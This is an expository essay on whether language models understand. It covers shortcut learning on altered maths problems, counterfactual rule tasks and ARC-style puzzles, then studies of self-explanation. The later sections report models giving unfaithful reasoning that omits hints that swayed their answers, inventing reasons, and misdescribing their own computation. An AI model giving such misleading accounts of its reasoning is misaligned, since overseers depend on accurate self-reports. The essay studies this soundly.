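All three systems solve the original problem, so their answers to it don't show how they differ. The system that memorised the answer would still look perfect if researchers made only irrelevant changes, as would the system that subtracts leftover numbers if they made only relevant ones.

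A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual questions but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning, and that all learning systems, including biological ones, may learn shortcuts. For example, a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "altogether" can get good marks for years. More problems of the same kind wouldn't expose the habit, because adding gives the right answer to those too.

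### School mathematics with altered details

The kiwi problem comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. Because the problems are public, models may have met them in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses that change the answer, and versions with an extra statement that seems relevant but isn't. These are the percentages of right answers for five of the 25 models:

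| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to GPT-4o but cost some smaller models several points. New numbers did more harm than new names.

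Adding relevant clauses to a problem can change its answer a lot. One problem asks for the price of an hour-long phone call that costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. The added clauses lower the rate again after 25 minutes and take 25% off large bills, which reduces the price from $31 to $18. The reasoning model o1-preview handled such additions almost perfectly. It did much worse when the added statement was irrelevant, so the length of the problems does not explain its errors.

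The kiwi problem included the irrelevant statement that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. o1-mini did the arithmetic correctly but subtracted those five kiwis, answering 185. Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, made the same mistake. Several models still did poorly when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, although some of the weaker ones improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

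### Slips, large numbers and leftover numbers

That conclusion is premature for the smaller drops. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found that changing the names and numbers made a statistically significant difference for only eight. The altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight.

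The remaining failures had different causes. The drop in one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it wrote a short program and let the computer run the calculation, so it could apparently set up the problems but not do the arithmetic. The drop in another, gemma-2b, disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing the known quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. Only two of the models seemed to be simply repeating patterns from training.

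A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that nothing changed. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a real drop of a few points is hard to detect. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to an earlier statistical criticism with a more basic argument. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve every version in which only the names differ, so any variation counts against a model. They grant that people make slips but believe, without having tested it, that slips are very rare on such easy problems, especially when people have something to write on.

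None of this accounts for the drops of about 19 to 67 points in the table that came from adding irrelevant statements, which Długosz and colleagues left out of their study. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt that test and added filler sentences for comparison. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect, filler with a number lowered scores by about 5 to 7 points, and the misleading statements lowered them by roughly 10. So extra text alone is not enough to cause the mistake, but an unneeded number makes it more likely, as one would expect of a system that has learned to use every number it is given.

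Better arithmetic doesn't fix this either. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model that already calculated reliably when reasoning in words was less robust to altered names and numbers when it solved the problems by writing code. If the model misreads a problem and writes the wrong program, the answer is wrong even though the computer runs the program correctly.

The scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview are out of date, and Długosz and colleagues tested no recent or proprietary models. These results therefore don't show that a leading model of 2026 still subtracts the small kiwis. Tests with changed rules and abstract puzzles provide more recent evidence.

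### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing a number in a problem doesn't change the method for solving it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of the task instead. This turns a philosopher's question, "what if things had been different?", into a test that a computer can mark. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the columns stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine and two ones.

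A model might fail only because it ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier check, such as asking which number comes after 18 in base 9. (It is 20.) They gave 11 kinds of task to four models from 2023. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the best of them, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Easier check |
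|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Say whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

GPT-4 did especially badly at chess. It always gave the new positions of the knights and bishops correctly, but its judgments of the openings were barely more accurate than guessing, which would get half of them right. It did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests its success depended partly on how often a rule appeared in its training data.

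However, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. These covered about 0.3% of the more than 5,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9. GPT-4 couldn't have improved so much from so few examples by recalling stored answers, so it must have had a procedure that it could apply to new sums but often didn't apply without help. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum, and they found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too.

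They also admit that some changed tasks may be harder for anyone. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician asked for a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key might need two steps, recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it. A drop in performance can therefore come from the extra work as well as from a method that works only in the familiar case.

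Later training did not remove the problem in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method also used to produce reasoning models. On problems with contrary-to-fact rules, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. Leading models are far larger, but changed rules still caused Claude Opus 4.7 some trouble in 2026, in the imaginary world where force is mass times velocity.

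### Right answers from unintended rules

In these experiments, researchers infer from a model's wrong answer that it used a shortcut, so they could miss any shortcut that happens to give the right answer. Researchers can look for such shortcuts with a set of visual puzzles.

The puzzles follow the format of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier collection of 480 such puzzles about 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved only 25% of these puzzles.

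In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three reasoning models as tables of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77.1%, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. The models also had to state the rule they used, which the researchers compared with the rule the puzzle's designers intended.

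In one puzzle, a person gave the correct rule: "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and deleting the first two. This fits all the examples but gives the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the digits that appeared least often and returned the second smallest of them. The answer was right, so the usual scoring would have given it full credit.

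The table shows which rules accompanied *correct* grids when the models worked from text and could also run programs:

| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

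The figures for people leave out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too vague to classify. If people had used odd rules in many of those cases, the gap would be smaller. Classifying the rules also took judgement, though four people who independently classified a sample agreed about 85% of the time.

More test grids wouldn't always have exposed an unintended rule. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the intended answer was the shape at the bottom of the pile, but Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule also worked on the puzzle's other test grids, because a partly covered shape has gaps. It would fail on a pile whose top shape was full of holes.

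A stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer. The models' rules matched their grids, right or wrong, in more than 90% of cases, which is some evidence that the models used those rules. But when Beger and colleagues repeated 48 of the tests, they classified a model's rules the same way all three times in only about 55% of cases, so we can't say that o3 interprets each puzzle in one consistent way.

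With pictures instead of digits, the scores were misleading in the other direction. Here o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could score low even with a correct idea of the rule.

Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a change that left the puzzles themselves the same. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which have no numerical order. Over two runs, the model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. The researchers suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to the standard digits. However, these were preliminary tests of one model, and symbols might simply be harder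 for it to process.

### Reasoning models on the successor tests

By 2026 the leading models could solve most of the original ARC puzzles, so *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested what else models could do with a puzzle's rule. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before". The name alludes to potemkin understanding, and the tests adapt the earlier ones on haikus and game theory.

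Five models were tested, and the three proprietary ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) solved 84–89% of the ordinary puzzles. All five models did worse when they had to succeed at all five uses of the rule. They managed this only 21–58% of the time, 25 to 52 points below each model's ordinary score. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they did so just 1–8% of the time, though those puzzles were probably also harder.

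Part of the gap arises because a model has to pass all five tests, and the small chances of failing each one add up. The study also mostly used settings that limit how long a model reasons. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs. Some failures were therefore lapses that the model might avoid on another attempt, so a low pass rate doesn't by itself show a fixed gap in understanding. But the models also often contradicted their own program for a rule when the program was correct, which these factors don't explain as well.

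Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested each rule on ten new grids. They made 1,600 puzzles that no model could have seen before and gave them to models with freely downloadable weights. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If the best model had had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, whatever the puzzle, it would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles. If it had either completely grasped or completely missed each rule, it would have got all ten right on 63.5% of them. Its actual result was between the two. It seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, either a rule that worked only on certain grids or trouble applying the right one.

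### Whether people fail too

A drop in a model's score is easier to interpret if we know how people would do on the same problems. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. They knew how to add, but they had learned at school that every problem has an answer and that the numbers in it are meant to be used. A language model could learn the same thing from similar problems.

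So a system that uses an irrelevant number hasn't understood that problem, or at least hasn't used what it understands, but it may still understand some arithmetic. Most adults would presumably laugh at the question about the captain, but neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested people on their altered tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may do worse under unfamiliar rules when rushed but can cope if they have time to check their work. That seems likely for base 9 but much less obvious for chess with the knights and bishops swapped, since many casual players would struggle even with the ordinary rules.

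People's accuracy on ConceptARC was 91% in the 2023 study, but only 73% in a later count of first attempts alone. For PotARCin's 50 new puzzles, the researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it. They did not measure how often people can also repair faulty grids and work backwards, so nobody knows how far a person's score would fall on all five tests.

The mistakes themselves can help distinguish a slip from a shortcut. Arithmetic slips should produce scattered wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. Subtracting five kiwis because they are small is a specific mistake with a clear cause, and two very different models both made it. One could also ask the model whether a small kiwi is still a kiwi. If it answered yes and still subtracted five, it would have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it, which is a different fault from lacking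 that knowledge.

### Who decides what is relevant

The kiwi problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has, so the small ones clearly count. Other problems in the same test are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, because donating items doesn't change what they cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. This misreading is understandable, since people don't usually put an "if" in a question unless it matters. Some drops in accuracy on this test may occur because models treat added details as relevant, as they normally would be in a question from a cooperative speaker.

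In the base 9 task, the researchers state the rule, so there is no doubt about which one they intend. In ConceptARC the solver has to find the rule, and any small set of examples fits many rules. Beger and colleagues avoid calling the unintended rules incorrect. The designers meant the digits to be arbitrary labels for colours, but the models were given digits, which have an order that colours lack, since 7 is greater than 3. People were shown the colours instead. They might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen the digits, but nobody has tested this.

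When people and a model work together, it matters whether the model shares their idea of what is relevant. Someone who shows a model three examples of a task wants it to continue in the way they had in mind. For other purposes, an unfamiliar pattern can be useful. Beger and colleagues give the example of discovering new patterns in protein sequences.

What matters in a problem about the natural world doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Air resistance affects a falling feather whether or not the person writing a test has thought of it. But someone still has to know this before they can write the test.

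## Experiments on whether models can explain

Beger and colleagues relied on models' self-explanations to classify the rules the models used on grid puzzles. Explaining a subject correctly is a separate ability from reporting accurately how one reached an answer. Someone who used a calculator to add 36 and 59 can work through the sum to show why it is 95, but this explanation would be a false account of how they got the answer.

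### Marking models like students

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały (2025) gave seven models an exam question in political philosophy. The question describes an imaginary world of thinking flat shapes, where shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the ruling Highest Council and no shape chooses how many angles it has. The models had to say what would make this world just according to John Rawls and, separately, Robert Nozick. Rawls allowed inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the worst-off benefit most. Nozick held that any distribution, however unequal, is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on voluntarily.

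Asghari and Biały first checked that models knew the two philosophers' work. They used perplexity, which for a text of N words is

P(text)^(−1/N)

or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. On the four models they could measure, a famous passage by Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0, and one by Nozick between 3.2 and 13.9. A remark by one of their colleagues, which no model could have seen, scored at least 140.

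They then marked the answers as they would mark students' essays. The table shows how many of the seven models succeeded.

| | Recalled the theory | Applied it to the shapes | Reflected on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | 7 | 5, and 1 partly | 1 |
| Nozick | 4, and 1 partly | 4 | 1 |

The best answers came from QwQ-32B-preview, an early reasoning model. It suggested that triangles could keep their advantage under Rawls's theory if the council they dominated adopted policies that helped shapes with more angles. This correctly applies Rawls's principle to a case he never discussed. On Nozick, it wrote that it was "a bit stuck" because his theory is mainly about holdings and transactions, which is a fair objection to the question. It still concluded that the system is just if the "initial acquisition of angle counts was just", although the shapes did nothing to acquire their angles.

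Two of the smallest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, got the scenario backwards and treated the shapes with fewer angles as the disadvantaged ones. Asghari and Biały found nothing online that connected either philosopher with geometric shapes. But Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel *Flatland* describes a society of shapes in which those with more sides rank higher. The two models may have followed the novel instead of the question, though nobody has tested this.

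Some of the marks are hard to defend. Llama-3.1-8B got full credit for applying Rawls even though it proposed giving priority to the shapes that were already ahead, while Qwen2.5-7B got only partial credit after the same misreading. The question didn't ask for reflection, so it is unsurprising that the only model to show any was trained to write out its reasoning. Asghari and Biały admit that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points.

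How well a model described a theory also didn't always match how well it applied it. Gemma-2-27B described Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Rawls's theory well but then proposed nothing specifically Rawlsian. Reid and Vempala similarly found that models explained algorithms better than they ran them. A high score for an explanation therefore doesn't show that the model used what it explained.

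### How one model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it did a sum with what happened inside the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where the researchers worked. They built a more readable approximation of the network from parts called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 9". They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

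For 36 + 59, two chains of features ran side by side:

- *The size of the sum.* Features for adding something near 57 led to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That one led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- *The last digit.* A feature for a number ending in 9 led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That one led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Like many people, the model had memorised the sums of one-digit numbers.

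The network combined the two results, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, to get 95. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. A rough estimate is enough because, as long as it is off by less than 5, the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But the researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before. The part about the ones has some basis, since one chain did depend on the 6 and the 9, but they found nothing corresponding to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1.

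Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right. Nobody had written down the method that resulted. Other networks may add differently. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes one that works out several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Such a model would also be wrong if it said that it carried the 1.

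The tracing method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and the readable version of the network doesn't match the original exactly. They therefore tested the features by changing them. When the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped it predict the publication year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

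The steps a model writes out can also accurately describe its computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes a problem involving the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features in the network for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. In another problem, involving the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. This is weaker evidence, because their method reveals only a fraction of what the network computes. When the researchers included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

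### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without looking inside the network. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used cues like this in 2023, including worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention the cues in their step-by-step reasoning. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), the models were rationalising answers that came from superficial cues.

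Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on two models specially trained in reasoning, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with freely downloadable weights. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports rates of 0% to 59.4% for the same model, depending on the type of cue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no special training in reasoning, never exceeded 6.7% on those cues. Reasoning models therefore seem more faithful, but there is no single figure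 for how faithful DeepSeek-R1 is. The rate also depends on how researchers judge whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A model could also score well by mentioning every cue, whether or not it affected the answer. The cue that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned most often had changed 63% of the answers that mentioned it, so a mention was only a moderately good sign that the cue had changed the answer.

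A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. "Suppress" may be too strong, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

Faults of this kind also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and when asked the reverse, with a good argument for each answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely. Written reasoning may also become a less useful record,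 because recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

An explanation can be informative even if it is incomplete. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed judging a model's explanation by whether a reader can use it to predict the model's answers to other questions. For example, if a model's explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, a reader should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient who is otherwise the same.

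Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test of this kind on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions about patients, employees and other cases, and explained its answers. Five other models then tried to predict what it would say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. In most of the tests, the second case came from real data and differed from the first in one or two respects. The score was

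gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, meaning the explanation removed 30% of their errors. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) made a similar comparison with human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

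However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Averaged across models, explanations removed only 6% of the predictors' errors on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes.

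Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with those of another model that had given the same answer. The replacements removed 28% to 33% of the predictor's errors, while the models' own explanations removed 30% to 36%. The models' own explanations were better in all five model families, but most of the benefit didn't require any special knowledge of how a model reached its answer.

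Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such special knowledge. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and then edited the prompt to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

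Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit like this would change their own behaviour, and the models became much better at it. But a different model trained on the same information predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The outside models in Mayne and colleagues' study had no such training, which may be why they did slightly worse. A model may explain itself a little better than others do because it has the right general expectations about its own behaviour, which an outsider can also learn.

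Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour instead of yes-or-no predictions. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Reporting preferences that training put there

It is hard to check a self-explanation when nobody knows the true cause of an answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by creating the causes themselves. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always preferred the flat with the higher value of

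w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

where each a is the flat's score on one attribute. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights. Common sense was no help either, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers inferred from new choices how heavily the models were actually weighing each attribute, and in separate sessions asked the models to report those weights. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not included in those examples. The training also improved reports about choices where the models relied on their own ideas of what a character would like, raising the correlations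 from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

So a model can give a fairly accurate account of what drives its choices, even when it can't have copied that account from anyone. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models arrived at their accounts by introspection. Learning to choose low ceilings may also have made the models more likely to say that low ceilings matter, without their reports depending on their choices. If so, a later change in the models' choices might not change their reports.

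### Planted concepts

Jack Lindsey, who also led the study of addition, tested this kind of dependence directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The paper counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and would have been different had the model's internal state been different. A model that correctly says it is a transformer may fail the second condition, because it could be repeating what it learned in training. The model also must not be able to infer its state from what it has already written.

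To find a pattern that stood for a concept, Lindsey recorded the network's activity when a prompt mentioned a particular word and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the network's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The patterns also didn't make the models say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was best when the model played its usual role of assistant, which suggests that the ability comes mostly from the later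 stages of training.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had planted the concept of bread in the network's activity just beforehand, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and it gave a reason for having thought of bread. Its answer about whether it meant to say the word therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as introspection requires, but it made up the reason.

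These abilities are narrow, and in 2025 they failed most of the time even in the best model Lindsey tested. Noticing a planted concept is also much simpler for a model than knowing how it added two numbers.

### People's accounts of themselves

People also invent reasons for their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't. A model does much the same when it switches to the professor's answer and gives other reasons.

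People are more accurate about some of their choices. Plunkett and colleagues report that the highest correlation anyone has found between the weights people say they use and those they actually use is about 0.80. Their models came close to that, but only after training on many examples of correct reports.

In 2002, Frank Keil and Leonid Rozenblit found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. They asked people to rate their understanding, write a step-by-step explanation of how each device works, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because many people discovered that they couldn't give the explanation they had expected to give. People overrated their understanding of devices more than their knowledge of facts or of procedures such as baking biscuits.

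The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings, but they may have known a great deal about stockings. The people in Keil's experiments, however, understood zips less well than they thought, and asking them for an explanation exposed this because they couldn't give one. Asking for an explanation is a less useful test of a language model, which can usually explain an idea fluently whether or not it can apply it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to write one.

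### Whether a false account counts against understanding

Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method that correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95. The description is mostly false as an account of how the model got the answer, but the method it did use is also a sound way to add two-digit numbers. The model showed a poor understanding of its own calculation, which is no reason to say that it understands addition poorly. Similarly, the mechanic who can't say how she diagnoses an engine still understands engines.

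The false explanation weakens one argument that the model understands addition. A teacher whose pupil explains carrying the 1 expects the pupil to do the same with 4,736 + 2,589, where estimating the size and finding the last digit would not be enough to determine the answer. That expectation is reasonable only if the explanation describes the method the pupil used. If explaining and adding are separate skills, as they seem to be in this model, the teacher has to test both. The false explanation isn't evidence that the model misunderstands addition, but it can't replace testing the model on more sums.

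The experiments with hints are less favourable to the models. Suppose a model chooses B on a chemistry question because a professor favours B, and then writes a page of chemistry in support. Relying on the professor may be sensible, but it isn't understanding the chemistry, as Morita's example of Alice and her textbook shows. Failing to mention the professor is a separate fault. If the model had written "I chose B because the professor did", its account would have been faithful but would have shown no better grasp of the chemistry. To test whether the page reflects any understanding, one could have the professor favour C instead. If the model then wrote an equally confident page in support of C, its arguments would depend on the professor's opinion rather than the chemistry.

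The two failures are hardest to separate when the explanation is supposed to justify the answer, as in ethics. GPT-5.2 said it was following a principle against taking active measures, then abandoned the principle when the men and women changed places. This counts against its self-knowledge, since something it didn't mention evidently affected the choice. It also counts against its understanding of the principle, at least on Baumberger's view that understanding requires a policy of using a theory when it is relevant. The model could have avoided the second criticism by saying the principle was only one of several considerations, but then it would have had to say what the others were.

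A doctor can check the reasons a model gives for a diagnosis. If the stated reason is that the patient has a rash, she can describe the same patient without the rash and see whether the diagnosis changes. This will show whether the rash mattered, but not how the network reached its answer.

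## Evidence from inside the models

A model can score well by using a shortcut, and it can give a good explanation that misdescribes how it reached its answer. Researchers can also look inside the network for the method it used. The findings matter most on a model-based account of understanding, but they can also help an ability theorist predict where a model will fail.

Researchers can record every number in a network, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. The difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the findings so far justify speaking of understanding in some cases. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers:

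- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as its names, descriptions and pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts and can keep track of facts that change.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that yields all of them.

### How to read a network

At each layer, a network's activity for one token is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Many researchers think networks represent things as directions in this space, and they call these directions features. For example, the further the point lies in the direction for cats, the more strongly the network represents a cat.

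One way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a small separate program that computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the network's list of numbers, w is a direction and b is a constant. Researchers adjust w and b until the score is positive for texts about cats and negative for other texts, then try the probe on new texts.

A probe finds only the features researchers choose to look for. Networks also seem to store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so the directions that represent the features overlap and a single neuron contributes to many of them. This is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the layer's neuron activations from a few items in a very large set of candidate features. They then read the texts that activate a candidate most strongly and judge what it stands for.

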